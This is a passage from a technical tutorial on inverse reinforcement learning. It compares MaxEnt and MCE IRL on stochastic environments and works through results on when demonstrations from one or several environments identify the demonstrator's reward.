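The term with r₂ − r₁ comes from the lucky trajectory, and the last term comes from the disastrous one. Lowering r₃ removes the last term but doesn't affect the first. If the waypoint and the goal have equal rewards, the safe trajectory is therefore at most 67 percent likely. For it to be 99 percent likely, the waypoint must be worth 3.9 more than the goal. MaxEnt thus explains caution by assigning the waypoint a higher reward than the goal, which rules out the intended reward, under which the waypoint is worth 1 less than the goal.

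Under MCE IRL, the safe move is better by r₁ − r₃, so the intended reward explains the demonstrator's behaviour almost perfectly. But the behaviour doesn't identify the intended reward, because both moves lead to one visit to the goal on average, and so r₂ doesn't affect the comparison. In the worked update, the goal's reward stayed at 0 while the waypoint's rose, so MCE IRL started from zero also returns a reward that ranks the waypoint above the goal.

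In the full version of RiskyPath, the agent can also wait at the waypoint, s1. Moving on at once is evidence that the goal is better than the waypoint. MCE IRL can fit both this choice and the demonstrator's caution. If the goal is worth 5, the waypoint 0 and the disaster state −100, it predicts that the demonstrator plays safe and then moves on 99.3 percent of the time.

MaxEnt cannot fit both. With two moves and a disaster state bad enough to ignore, the safe trajectory has probability

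1 / (1 + ½exp(r₂ − r₁) + exp(r₁ − r₂))

Raising the waypoint's reward makes the lucky trajectory less likely but waiting more likely. Under the best possible choice of state rewards, the waypoint's reward is 0.35 below the goal's, and the route that the demonstrator always takes has a probability of only 41 percent.

If the reward can depend on the action, a researcher using MaxEnt can put a large penalty on the risky move itself. This penalty fits the behaviour but gives the wrong reason for it. An agent planning with this reward would avoid the risky move even where the move always succeeds.

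### Tests of the two models

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) included RiskyPath in a benchmark of small diagnostic tasks, each designed to expose one kind of fault. They set a horizon of five steps and computed the optimal policy to generate demonstrations. They ran each algorithm with 15 random seeds for 500,000 timesteps and calculated the exact expected return of the policy it learned. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1. A policy that always takes the risky move would score about −1, since a random policy takes it only half the time.

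As Freire and colleagues expected, MaxEnt IRL performed poorly on RiskyPath and MCE IRL performed well. The benchmark also included two adversarial methods, a method that learns from comparisons between trajectories, and behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions by supervised learning. Freire and colleagues report that these algorithms avoided MaxEnt IRL's problem because they work with individual state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories.

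These scores measure only the learned policies, and behavioural cloning learns no reward. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that the fault in MaxEnt affects behaviour, but weak evidence that MCE IRL recovers rewards. The test specification in the paper's appendix gives s1 and s2 as the outcomes of the risky move. This seems to be a misprint for s2 and s3, because otherwise the agent could never reach the disaster state.

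Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested MCE IRL on a simulated helicopter with random dynamics. They generated five imperfect demonstrations of hovering, each 100 steps long, and fitted a cost function to them. The optimal controller for this fitted cost performed better than the demonstrations under the original cost. A controller based on maximum margin planning, an earlier IRL method, performed poorly because no single cost function made the imperfect flights optimal. But the experiment tests how well the method tolerates a demonstrator's mistakes more than how it handles random outcomes. With linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, the noise only adds a constant to every value, so it doesn't change the best controls.

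### When MaxEnt is close enough

Ziebart and colleagues justified the 2008 formula by assuming that random transitions have a limited effect on behaviour. They did not need this assumption for the taxi data, because they modelled Pittsburgh's roads as a deterministic MDP with more than 300,000 states, in which a driver who turns left always ends up on the road to the left.

The two-room environment illustrates what "limited" means. Suppose p = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and the demonstrator has one move left, after which it collects the reward of the room it lands in. The advantage of aiming for B is 0.70 under MaxEnt and 0.72 under MCE IRL. Both models predict that the demonstrator aims for B about 67 percent of the time, so the approximation works well here.

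If the reward for B is 10 instead of 1, MCE IRL predicts that the demonstrator aims for B 99.9 percent of the time, while MaxEnt predicts only 90 percent. When rewards depend only on the room, MaxEnt can never predict more than 90 percent, because an agent that aims for A can still slip into B and receive its reward. This makes aiming for B at most (1 − p)/p = 9 times as likely as aiming for A, however large the reward is. MaxEnt with p = 0.1 therefore cannot fit a demonstrator who aims for B 95 percent of the time. Even with a low slip probability, MaxEnt is safe only if the differences in reward are small relative to λ.

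Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the MaxEnt model by deriving it differently. They start from q(τ), the product of the transition probabilities along each trajectory, which depends only on the environment. They then find the distribution p(τ) that matches the demonstrator's feature totals and is closest to q in Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(τ) log(p(τ)/q(τ)). The solution is exactly q(τ)exp(R(τ))/Z, and the derivation does not need the assumption of limited randomness.

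The derivation gives the formula a rigorous basis but does not remove the fault. It lets p change the probabilities of both actions and their outcomes, subject to a penalty, but a demonstrator can control only its actions. Suppose every action leads to every state with equal probability. The agent has no control over where it goes, but the model still predicts that it will spend more time in states with higher rewards.

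Snoswell and colleagues also found that the published MaxEnt algorithms only approximate the model's expected feature totals. The 2008 algorithm uses the MaxEnt rule to choose actions but the real transition probabilities to predict where they lead. In RiskyPath with the intended reward, it would predict a 29 percent chance of reaching the goal early and a 29 percent chance of disaster, whereas the exact model predicts 58 percent and almost 0.

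They wrote an exact algorithm and tested it on FrozenLake, a slippery gridworld with 16 states. They measured a learned reward's error as the true value an agent loses by planning with it, summed over all starting states. With 50 demonstrations, the exact algorithm's average error was 55.2, compared with 634.0 for the 2008 algorithm and 596.7 for a 2010 revision of MaxEnt. They did not compare it with MCE IRL.

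The optimal policy in FrozenLake reaches the goal in only about 82 percent of episodes, and the exact algorithm's error levelled off above zero as the number of demonstrations grew. When the researchers kept only the successful episodes, the error fell to zero. This is expected of a model that treats outcomes as partly chosen, because under such a model a failed episode counts as evidence that the demonstrator wanted to fail. The researchers could filter out failures because they already knew the goal, which IRL is normally supposed to infer.

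Some later methods that use neural networks have the same limitation. Gleave and Toyer note that guided cost learning builds on the deterministic MaxEnt model, and that many key results for adversarial IRL also require deterministic transitions.

### The same estimator in economics

MCE IRL with a linear reward is equivalent to a method that the economist John Rust published in 1987. He attributed noise in the demonstrator's choices to hidden shocks to their rewards. His estimator solves the resulting Bellman equation for a trial set of reward weights, calculates the probability of the observed choices, and adjusts the weights to make those choices as likely as possible.

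The equivalence rests on two proofs. Kang proves that hidden Gumbel shocks and soft-optimality lead to the same policy. With λ = 1, the shocks must have a scale of 1, but their average doesn't matter because it only shifts every Q-value by the same constant. Gleave and Toyer prove that, when the reward is linear in its features, the difference between the demonstrator's and the model's feature totals is also the gradient of the log-likelihood of the demonstrator's choices. The update in step 3 therefore follows the gradient of the same likelihood that Rust's estimator maximizes. Every local maximum of this likelihood is a global maximum, although the likelihood can be flat in some directions, as it was for the goal's reward in RiskyPath.

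The match is exact only under some conditions. Gleave and Toyer's proof assumes that outcomes in the data occur in their true proportions, which is only approximately true of a small sample. Discounting also matters, because with γ below 1, MCE IRL multiplies the log-probability of the choice at step t by γᵗ, whereas an ordinary likelihood weights every choice equally. At γ = 0.9, a choice 20 steps after the first has 12 percent of its weight. If the model of the demonstrator is correct, both weightings are valid, and the choice between them mainly affects how precisely a limited sample determines the reward. If the model is wrong, the two weightings can lead to different rewards even with unlimited data.

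## Checking what one environment can identify

Suppose a researcher has the right model of the demonstrator and unlimited data from one environment, and knows the policy π, the transition probabilities T, the discount factor γ and the entropy weight λ exactly. Many rewards would still fit the policy. Cao and colleagues give a formula for all of them, so the researcher can work out which parts of the reward the data can determine before running any IRL method.

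### A formula for every reward that fits

Theorem 1 in their paper concerns a soft-optimal policy that gives every action some probability. Choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward then makes π soft-optimal and has v as its value function:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

No other reward works for the same v. Soft-optimality means that λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and we get the formula by writing out Q, replacing V with v, and rearranging.

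It remains to show that the reward in the formula really has v as its value function. Let V be the value function it does have, and let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ. Putting the formula into the soft Bellman equations gives

exp(g(s)) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp(γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) g(s′))

Let m be the smallest value of g. Each inner sum is an average of values of g, so it is at least m, and the right-hand side is at least exp(γm). In a state where g equals m, we therefore have m ≥ γm, so m ≥ 0 because γ is below 1. Similarly, the largest value of g is at most 0. So g is 0 everywhere, and V equals v.

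Setting v = 0 gives the reward r̂ = λ log π, which predicts the same behaviour in every environment. If v is the demonstrator's true value function, the formula gives the intended reward. Both rewards are equally consistent with the policy.

With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action frequencies in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, the values of v in each state. A gridworld with 64 cells and five actions has 320 unknown rewards and 256 independent action frequencies, so 64 numbers remain free however long the recording is. One of these only adds a constant to the reward.

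Kang credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving an equivalent result in 2002. Any two rewards that fit the observed behavior differ by potential shaping that uses the average potential over next states instead of the potential of the actual next state. This is the version of shaping that is unsafe for transfer.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a randomly generated environment with 10 states and 5 actions. They gave an optimiser the exact policy and transition probabilities, which ruled out sampling error, and ran it from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy with errors of around 0.0001 but did not match the true reward.

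### Solving the two rooms

In the two-room environment with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and p = 0.1, being in B is worth 1 more than being in A, and the demonstrator aims for B 67.3 percent of the time in either room.

An observer who chooses v = 0 infers a reward of log 0.673 = −0.397 for aiming for B and log 0.327 = −1.117 for aiming for A, whichever room the demonstrator is in. Under this rival reward, which fits perfectly at p = 0.1, the demonstrator likes aiming for B but is indifferent to being there.

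To find the other candidates, we can set v(A) = 0 and v(B) = d. The formula then gives d more reward for being in B than for being in A, and 0.72(1 − d) more for aiming for B than for aiming for A. The intended reward has d = 1, and the rival has d = 0.

| d | Extra reward for being in B | Extra reward for aiming for B | Aims for B at p = 0.1 | Aims for B at p = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
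| 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 67.3% | 58.9% |
| 2 | 2 | −0.72 | 67.3% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 3 | −1.44 | 67.3% | 41.1% |

At p = 0.3 the true frequency is 58.9 percent, but the rival still predicts 67.3 percent. Other values of d can produce any prediction between 0 and 100 percent. A researcher therefore cannot predict behaviour at p = 0.3 from data at p = 0.1 without adding an assumption or watching the demonstrator in a second environment.

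### Inequalities for a hard-optimal demonstrator

A hard-optimal demonstrator reveals less, because its behaviour shows only which action is best. Ng and Russell described the full set of rewards that fit such a policy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their condition for a reward that depends only on the state. The current reward is the same for every action, so it cancels, and the chosen action π(s) must lead to the best future:

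Σₛ′ T(s′|s,π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every s and a

In the two rooms, the demonstrator always aims for B, and the inequality reduces to r(B) ≥ r(A), so a difference of 0.001 fits as well as one of 1,000. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal and the reward depends only on the room, the 67.3 percent implies a difference of exactly 1. Choice noise therefore helps the observer determine the size of the difference, but only if it follows the exponential rule with a known λ.

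### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in each state, known as an anchor action. In Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the cost of a new engine is part of the model. Kang sets out the proof that an anchor identifies all the other rewards. Write a₀ for the anchor, and set its reward to 0 and λ to 1. The formula then becomes

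V(s) = γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a₀) V(s′) − log π(a₀|s)

Each state has one such linear equation, and together these equations have exactly one solution. Once V is known, the formula gives the reward of every other action.

Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", since it doesn't limit the preferences that the model can represent. This is true for behaviour in one environment, but when the reward is transferred to another, the anchor's reward is an assumption about the demonstrator that can be wrong. Suppose a researcher studying the two rooms sets the reward for aiming for A to 0 in both rooms. The equations give V = 11.17 in both, and a reward of 0.72 for aiming for B. The recovered reward is the rival reward plus a constant, and it wrongly predicts 67.3 percent at p = 0.3. If the researcher had known that aiming for A is worth 0 in room A and 1 in room B, the same method would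 have returned the intended reward.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the reward is the same for every action in a state, it cancels from the comparison between any two actions a and b:

λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = γ Σₛ′ [T(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,b)] v(s′)

For the two rooms, this becomes 0.72 = 0.72 × [v(B) − v(A)], so v(B) − v(A) = 1. The formula then gives −1.207 for room A and −0.207 for room B. These values are the intended rewards minus a constant.

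Each room gives one equation, and the two equations share a single unknown, so the data can contradict the assumption that reward depends only on the state. If the demonstrator aimed for B 67.3 percent of the time in room A but 80 percent in room B, the equation for room B would require a gap of 1.93, and no state-only reward would fit. But data that satisfy both equations don't prove the assumption. A demonstrator that cares only about aiming behaves identically in both rooms, so its data satisfy both equations and the researcher wrongly infers that it likes room B.

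Even when the assumption is true, the actions must differ enough in where they lead. Cao and colleagues prove that the data identify a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when, for every non-constant function v of the state, the average next value of v depends on the action in at least one state. Kang makes the same point and adds that it isn't enough for the transition probabilities to depend on the action. For example, an environment might have three rooms, A, B and C, and two actions. From any room, one action leads to A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the other with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The demonstrator's choices show how much it prefers A to B but nothing about C, because it lands in C 10 percent of the time whichever action it takes.

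Cao and colleagues also give a version that is easier to check. It applies when transitions are deterministic, or when each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. The data identify the reward if and only if chains of links connect all the states. A chessboard on which the agent must move to a neighbouring square at every step fails this test, because each square leads only to squares of the opposite colour. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 1 from that of every white square changes the return of every route from a given square by the same amount, so the demonstrator's behaviour stays the same.

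Adversarial IRL, a 2018 method that trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's steps from an imitator's, relies on a similar condition. The classifier scores each step by g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is meant to be the reward and h a potential. Kang shows that if the method fits perfectly, the score equals log π(a|s). Kang also shows that g then matches the reward up to a constant if transitions are deterministic, the reward depends only on the state and the states are linked. With random transitions, a perfect fit may be impossible. In the two rooms, it would require the score for landing in B to be −0.397 after aiming for B and −1.117 after aiming for A, but the score doesn't depend on the aim.

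### A fixed reward and a deadline

An episode that ends at a known time gives the observer another way to separate present from future reward, because future reward matters less as the end approaches, while the reward for each step stays the same.

Suppose the demonstrator in the two rooms acts twice, starting in A, and nothing after the second action matters to it, so its second choice depends only on immediate reward. Under the intended reward, it aims for B 50 percent of the time on that choice, and under the rival, 67.3 percent. An observer who sees 50 percent in both rooms knows that aiming has no reward of its own. The first choice, still 67.3 percent for B, then shows that being in B is worth 1 more than being in A.

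Cao and colleagues state two conditions for this to work in general. The first, full access, requires that the demonstrator could be in any state at the last step. The second, full action-rank, is about the expected discounted number of visits to each of the n states. Each sequence of actions gives a list of these n numbers, and n of the lists must be linearly independent. For the two-step episode, the lists are (1.81, 0.09) if the first action aims for A and (1.09, 0.81) if it aims for B. Neither is a multiple of the other, so the condition holds. When an environment has full access, the policy identifies the reward up to a constant if full action-rank also holds, but the reward remains ambiguous if it doesn't.

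The theorem also requires the observer to know what the final state is worth to the demonstrator. Suppose a researcher cuts a two-step window out of a longer recording and treats its end as a deadline. The demonstrator, who expects to continue past that point, aims for B 67.3 percent of the time at both steps. The researcher then infers the rival reward, in which aiming for B is worth 0.72 and the rooms are equally good.

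Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out the deterministic case, in which the frequencies of trajectories determine their total rewards up to a constant. Each total is a weighted sum of single-step rewards, so finding those rewards means solving a system of linear equations. If the agent can get from any state to any other, a long enough episode identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. The chessboard fails this test because all its loops have even length. Letting the agent stay put on a single square would fix this, since staying is a loop of length 1. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer what mice value in a maze to let the mice stay still.

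They left random transitions as an open question. Cao and colleagues' rank condition covers random transitions in principle, but checking it means listing action sequences, and there are more than 200 million of them with four actions and 15 steps. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) gives a test that runs in polynomial time. The test uses the formula for the reward at each time step, with a separate v for each step, and requires all the steps to share one reward. It then computes which changes to the reward leave every equation satisfied. If the only such change is adding a constant, the environment identifies the reward.

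They applied the test to 5 × 5 gridworlds in which a move succeeds with probability 0.9 and episodes last 15 steps. The reward was identifiable in the open grid, but not after they removed all transitions from a cell to itself, as the chessboard example would suggest. In another grid, a wall forced the agent to climb the left-hand column before going anywhere else, and the test showed that the reward in that column was ambiguous. Every trajectory passes through those cells in the same order, so their overall level of reward never affects a decision.

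### Features and the rank check

Many researchers assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which leaves fewer numbers to find. Shehab and colleagues show that this assumption can make the reward identifiable in an environment that fails their test. In the grid with the wall, they let the reward depend only on the distances to a burger joint and a charging station. Of the four placements of these landmarks that they report, the data identified the reward exactly for three and up to a constant for the fourth. A constant stays ambiguous only if some weighted sum of the features equals the same nonzero number in every state. This happens when the landmarks are in opposite corners, where the two distances always sum to 8.

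The assumption helps only if the true reward is such a sum, and the features must also be distinguishable from behaviour. EconIRL's *Gridworld navigation* (2026), part of the documentation of a software package with estimators from economics and machine learning, illustrates a quick check on the second point. The agent moves deterministically on an 8 × 8 grid, can go in four directions or stay put, and cannot leave the goal once it arrives. The reward has three features:

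- a penalty for every step outside the goal, with weight −0.1
- a bonus for any action that ends in the goal, with weight 10
- a penalty that grows with the distance from the goal, with weight 0.1

None of these features is a combination of the others, so the feature table has full rank, 3. The check then subtracts the features of a reference action from those of every other action in the same state. The step penalty and the distance penalty are the same for all actions, so both become zero, and the rank falls to 1. EconIRL concludes that the two penalties "cancel out of every choice probability" and that only the bonus is identifiable.

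This conclusion is too strong, because a feature that is the same for every action now can still affect choices by making some future states better than others. In the two-room example, the feature "in room B" has an action-contrast rank of 0, yet it is the only reason the demonstrator aims for B more than half the time. EconIRL's *Reward Projection and Feature Rank* presents the check as a later step, for use after a researcher has accounted for the effect of future states and recovered the differences in reward between actions. Used alone, the check can indicate an ambiguity that doesn't exist.

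Theorem 1 leads to a check that takes the future into account. It uses a table with a row for each state-action pair (s, a), a column for each feature, and a column for each state x. The entry in the column for x is −γT(x|s,a), plus 1 if s = x. Changing the feature weights leaves behaviour the same exactly when some linear combination of the state columns equals the resulting change in reward. The data therefore identify every weight if the rank of the table equals the number of features plus the number of states.

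For the 8 × 8 grid, the table has 67 columns and a rank of 66, so the data identify two of the three directions. They identify the distance weight, but they miss a direction that mixes the step penalty with the bonus. In EconIRL's formula, the agent receives the bonus on every step it spends in the goal, and the discount factor is 0.95. Adding 1 to the reward for each step outside the goal and 0.95 to the bonus therefore raises the return from every cell outside the goal by exactly 20, regardless of when or whether the agent reaches the goal.

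EconIRL also ran its estimators three times on data from 500 simulated agents. It measured the distance between the estimated and true choice probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match. MCE IRL averaged 0.3632 and Rust's estimator averaged 0.0004. Poor optimisation seems a likelier cause of this gap than drift along the unidentified directions, which EconIRL warns can affect MCE IRL. None of the three MCE IRL runs met its own convergence criterion, and Rust's estimator faces the same unidentified directions and maximises almost the same likelihood.

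### Rewards that change over time

A deadline helps only if the reward stays fixed. If the reward can change at every step, the researcher can choose a new v for each step, and the ambiguity returns in full. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) therefore assumes either that the reward rarely changes (sparsity) or that it always combines the same few unknown features (low rank).

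For the first, they find the reward with the fewest changes. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards for as long as one fixed reward can explain the policy, then starts a new interval. They prove that this always gives the minimum number of changes. They tested it on a windy 5 × 5 grid with 50 steps, during which the reward changed five times. From the exact policy or from 8 million trajectories, it found every change at the right time. From 1 million trajectories it found 3.5 changes on average, and from 200,000 only 1.1. With less data, a reward history with fewer changes was enough to explain the noisy estimate of the policy.

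For the second assumption, they look for a table of rewards over time with the lowest possible rank. This is hard to compute, so they minimise the sum of the table's singular values instead. They learned rewards from the exact policy in an open grid and used them to plan in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with "sticky" cells that hold the agent in place 80 percent of the time. They scored each plan by the likelihood it gave to trajectories from the true optimal policy. The learned rewards closed 94 percent of the gap between keeping the old policy and planning with the true reward in the grid with barriers, and 73 percent in the sticky grid. The test favoured the method because they had generated the true rewards from two features, but it does show that one environment can support useful transfer when the extra assumption is correct.

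### How slips help and hurt

Random transitions can take the demonstrator to states it would otherwise never visit. A hard-optimal demonstrator that starts in room B and never slips stays there, so the observer never sees what it would do in A. At p = 0.1, it spends a tenth of its time in A. Slips can also reveal the reward of a state that no action aims for. If a path along the edge of a pit carries a 10 percent risk of falling in, each extra unit of loss from falling lowers the path's value by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so a soft-optimal demonstrator takes it less often.

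For the reward to be identifiable, the choice of action must also affect how likely the agent is to reach a state. Suppose that every move on the chessboard has a 2 percent chance of leaving the agent where it is. The agent can now be on either colour at any late enough step, so full access is possible. But the reward remains ambiguous, because the next square's colour has the same probabilities whatever the agent chooses. The chance of staying put would help only if it differed between actions.

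Kim and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. Even if one state has a reward 10 higher than the others, a soft-optimal demonstrator chooses actions uniformly at random, as it would if all states were equally good. The observer sees every state equally often and cannot tell which one is better.

Below this extreme, slips blur the difference between actions, and the observer needs more data. In the two rooms with a room-only reward, the logarithm of the odds of aiming for B is γ(1 − 2p) times the difference in reward. The observer estimates these odds from the demonstrator's choices and divides by γ(1 − 2p), which also magnifies any sampling error. The table gives the approximate number of choices needed to estimate the difference of 1 with a standard error of 0.1:

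| Slip probability | Aims for B | Choices needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 71.1% | 600 |
| 0.1 | 67.3% | 880 |
| 0.3 | 58.9% | 3,200 |
| 0.45 | 52.2% | 49,500 |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | No number is enough |

A rank check gives the same answer in the first four rows, because the reward is identifiable in theory whenever p is not 1/2. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend also checking how well conditioned the equations are, meaning how much a small error in the data can change the solution. These figures assume that the observer knows p. If the observer has to estimate p, an error in the estimate changes the number they divide by, and at p = 0.45 even a small error matters.

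## Using several environments to narrow the ambiguity

At a slip probability of 0.1, a demonstrator who likes being in room B behaves the same as one who only likes aiming for it. At 0.3 the two behave differently, so an observer who watches the same demonstrator at both slip probabilities can tell the two rewards apart.

### Solving the two rooms with two slip probabilities

Let d be the extra reward for being in B and b the extra reward for aiming for B, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1 as before. The log-odds of aiming for B are the logarithm of the probability of aiming for B divided by the probability of aiming for A. They equal

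b + 0.9(1 − 2p)d

because aiming for B raises the chance of landing there by 1 − 2p, and B is worth d more than A. If the demonstrator has the intended reward, the observer measures log-odds of 0.72 at p = 0.1 and 0.36 at p = 0.3:

b + 0.72d = 0.72

b + 0.36d = 0.36

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes b and leaves 0.36d = 0.36, so d = 1. The coefficient 0.36 is 2 × 0.9 × 0.2, or twice the discount factor times the difference between the slip probabilities. Substituting d = 1 into either equation gives b = 0, which is the intended reward up to a constant. The rival reward, with d = 0 and b = 0.72, would require log-odds of 0.72 in both environments.

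The calculation is short because the demonstrator behaves the same way in both rooms, so the value gap between the rooms is d at every slip probability. In general, the value function changes with the environment, so the observer has to solve for a separate one in each.

### The general condition

In a single environment, an observer can add w(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) w(s′) to the reward, for any function w, without changing the soft-optimal policy. In a second environment, with transition probabilities T̃ and discount factor γ̃, the hidden changes have the same form with another function w̃. A change stays hidden in both environments only if

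w(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σₛ′ T̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′) for every s and a

Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if this equation forces w or w̃ to be constant. A constant w only adds a constant to the reward. They prove (Theorem 2) that if two soft-optimal demonstrators share a reward and their environments are value-distinguishing, the two policies together identify the reward up to a constant. They use the formula for every reward that fits a policy to write the reward in terms of each demonstrator's policy and value function, then set the two expressions equal. With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations for the 2n unknown values.

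The equations may also have no solution, in which case the demonstrators can't share a reward. The two rooms provide one check for a shared reward. The log-odds of aiming for B may differ between room A and room B, but if the reward is shared, the difference must be the same at both slip probabilities.

It is hard to verify the condition directly, because it covers every possible w. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a rank test. Their table has the same state columns as the single-environment rank check, with one set of columns for each environment. The two policies identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the table has rank 2n − 1. For the two rooms it is:

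| Room and aim | A, p = 0.1 | B, p = 0.1 | A, p = 0.3 | B, p = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In A, aims for A | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.27 |
| In A, aims for B | 0.91 | −0.81 | 0.73 | −0.63 |
| In B, aims for A | −0.81 | 0.91 | −0.63 | 0.73 |
| In B, aims for B | −0.09 | 0.19 | −0.27 | 0.37 |

The rank is 3, as required. If p were 0.1 in both environments, the last two columns would repeat the first two and the rank would be 2.

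Rolland and colleagues applied the rank test to a gridworld with 100 cells, in which a move sends the agent to a random neighbouring cell with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. The pair passed, and the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant. One hundred randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions also passed the test. Their theory assumes the observer knows both policies exactly, so these results confirm the algebra but don't show how much data a researcher would need.

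Two demonstrators in the same environment can also be enough if one is more patient than the other. In the two rooms at p = 0.1, a demonstrator with γ = 0.5 has log-odds of b + 0.4d, which again differs from b + 0.72d. Rolland and colleagues prove that an observer can identify the reward from demonstrators with different discount factors under the same condition that makes a state-only reward identifiable from one demonstrator. The observer must also know both discount factors.

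### When the environments are too similar

The observer finds d by dividing the difference in log-odds by 1.8 times the difference in slip probability. With slip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, an error of 0.01 in the log-odds difference shifts d by 0.01/0.36, or about 0.03. With slip probabilities of 0.10 and 0.12, the divisor is only 0.036, and the same error shifts d by about 0.28.

The rank is 3 in both cases, so the rank test does not reveal the problem. Cao and colleagues measure how well conditioned the equations are by the ratio of the largest to the second-smallest singular value, and a high ratio is bad. (The smallest is always zero, because of the constant.) The last column below gives the approximate number of choices that the observer needs from each environment to estimate d with a standard error of 0.1, pooling the choices from both rooms:

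| Slip probabilities | Shift in d from an error of 0.01 | Singular value ratio | Choices needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.03 | 11 | 6,700 |
| 0.10 and 0.12 | 0.28 | 83 | 700,000 |

About 880 choices at p = 0.1 were enough when the reward was assumed to depend only on the room, so dropping that assumption means many more choices are needed, even when the environments are quite different.

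The rank test can also mislead an observer who has to estimate the slip probabilities. Two estimates are almost never equal, so the table will have rank 3 even if the true probabilities are the same. A safer version from Rolland and colleagues requires the second-smallest singular value to exceed a threshold proportional to the error in the transition matrices. In the two rooms, slip probabilities of 0.10 and 0.12 pass only if the observer knows each to within about 0.008, while 0.1 and 0.3 pass with errors of up to about 0.05.

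### Things the demonstrator cannot influence

Some ambiguities remain however many environments the observer uses. Suppose the two rooms have weather, and the demonstrator receives an extra reward of 5 on every sunny day. The demonstrator can't make sunshine more likely, so the bonus adds the same amount to the value of every action and doesn't affect which action it chooses. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators can identify the reward if the state includes a variable that changes independently of the actions and of everything else in the state. This holds even if the variable behaves differently in each environment.

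The ambiguity is harmless as long as the demonstrator can't control the weather. It would matter in a new environment where an action could take the demonstrator somewhere sunnier.

A recovered reward can sometimes transfer to a new environment without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward consistent with two demonstrators gives an optimal policy in a third environment if and only if observing a demonstrator there would rule out none of those rewards. They tested this in a 400-state gridworld where wind pushes the agent one extra step in a random direction. The reward recovered from four demonstrators, each with a different distribution of winds, did not match the true reward. It still gave the optimal policy under a wind distribution that none of the four had faced, and further demonstrators would have added no information.

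They also studied a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With two environments whose productivity shocks differed in size, the rank was 552, far below the 799 needed to identify the reward. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the same two environments were enough to identify all three weights exactly.

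### Gambles and a hard-optimal demonstrator

A hard-optimal demonstrator with the intended reward always aims for B at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.3. The second environment adds nothing because there are no choice frequencies to compare. To measure this kind of demonstrator's reward, the observer has to find the point where it switches its choice.

Suppose three prizes are worth 0, m and 1, with m between 0 and 1. If the demonstrator chooses between certain, immediate prizes, its choices reveal their order but not the value of m. Suppose it instead chooses between the middle prize for certain and a gamble that gives the best prize with probability q and the worst otherwise. The gamble has an expected reward of q, so a demonstrator that maximises expected reward takes it if q exceeds m and refuses it if q is below m. A demonstrator that dislikes risk would also refuse some gambles with q above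 m. In a gridworld, the gamble could be a move towards the best prize that slips to the worst with probability 1 − q.

By varying q, the observer can bracket m. If m is 0.37, the search begins like this:

| q | Choice | What the observer learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Gamble | m is at most 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Sure prize | m is at least 0.25 |
| 0.375 | Gamble | m is at most 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | Sure prize | m is at least 0.3125 |

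Each choice halves the interval, so ten choices determine m to within 0.001. Here random outcomes help the observer because they put the prizes on a common scale.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) build a complete method on this gamble. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the experimenter can set any transition probabilities. To find the best state, the experimenter first pairs up the candidates and lets the demonstrator either stay in a state or move to its partner. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and eliminates half the candidates. A similar search finds the worst state. In every other state, the demonstrator then chooses between staying and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state, and the experimenter adjusts the odds for each state separately.

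The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the required accuracy. About 20 are enough for 100 states and an accuracy of 1 percent of the reward range. The method identifies the reward up to scale and a constant, which is the most that a hard-optimal demonstrator can reveal. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, Cao and colleagues typically need only two environments, and the known λ fixes the scale.

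### Choosing among mazes

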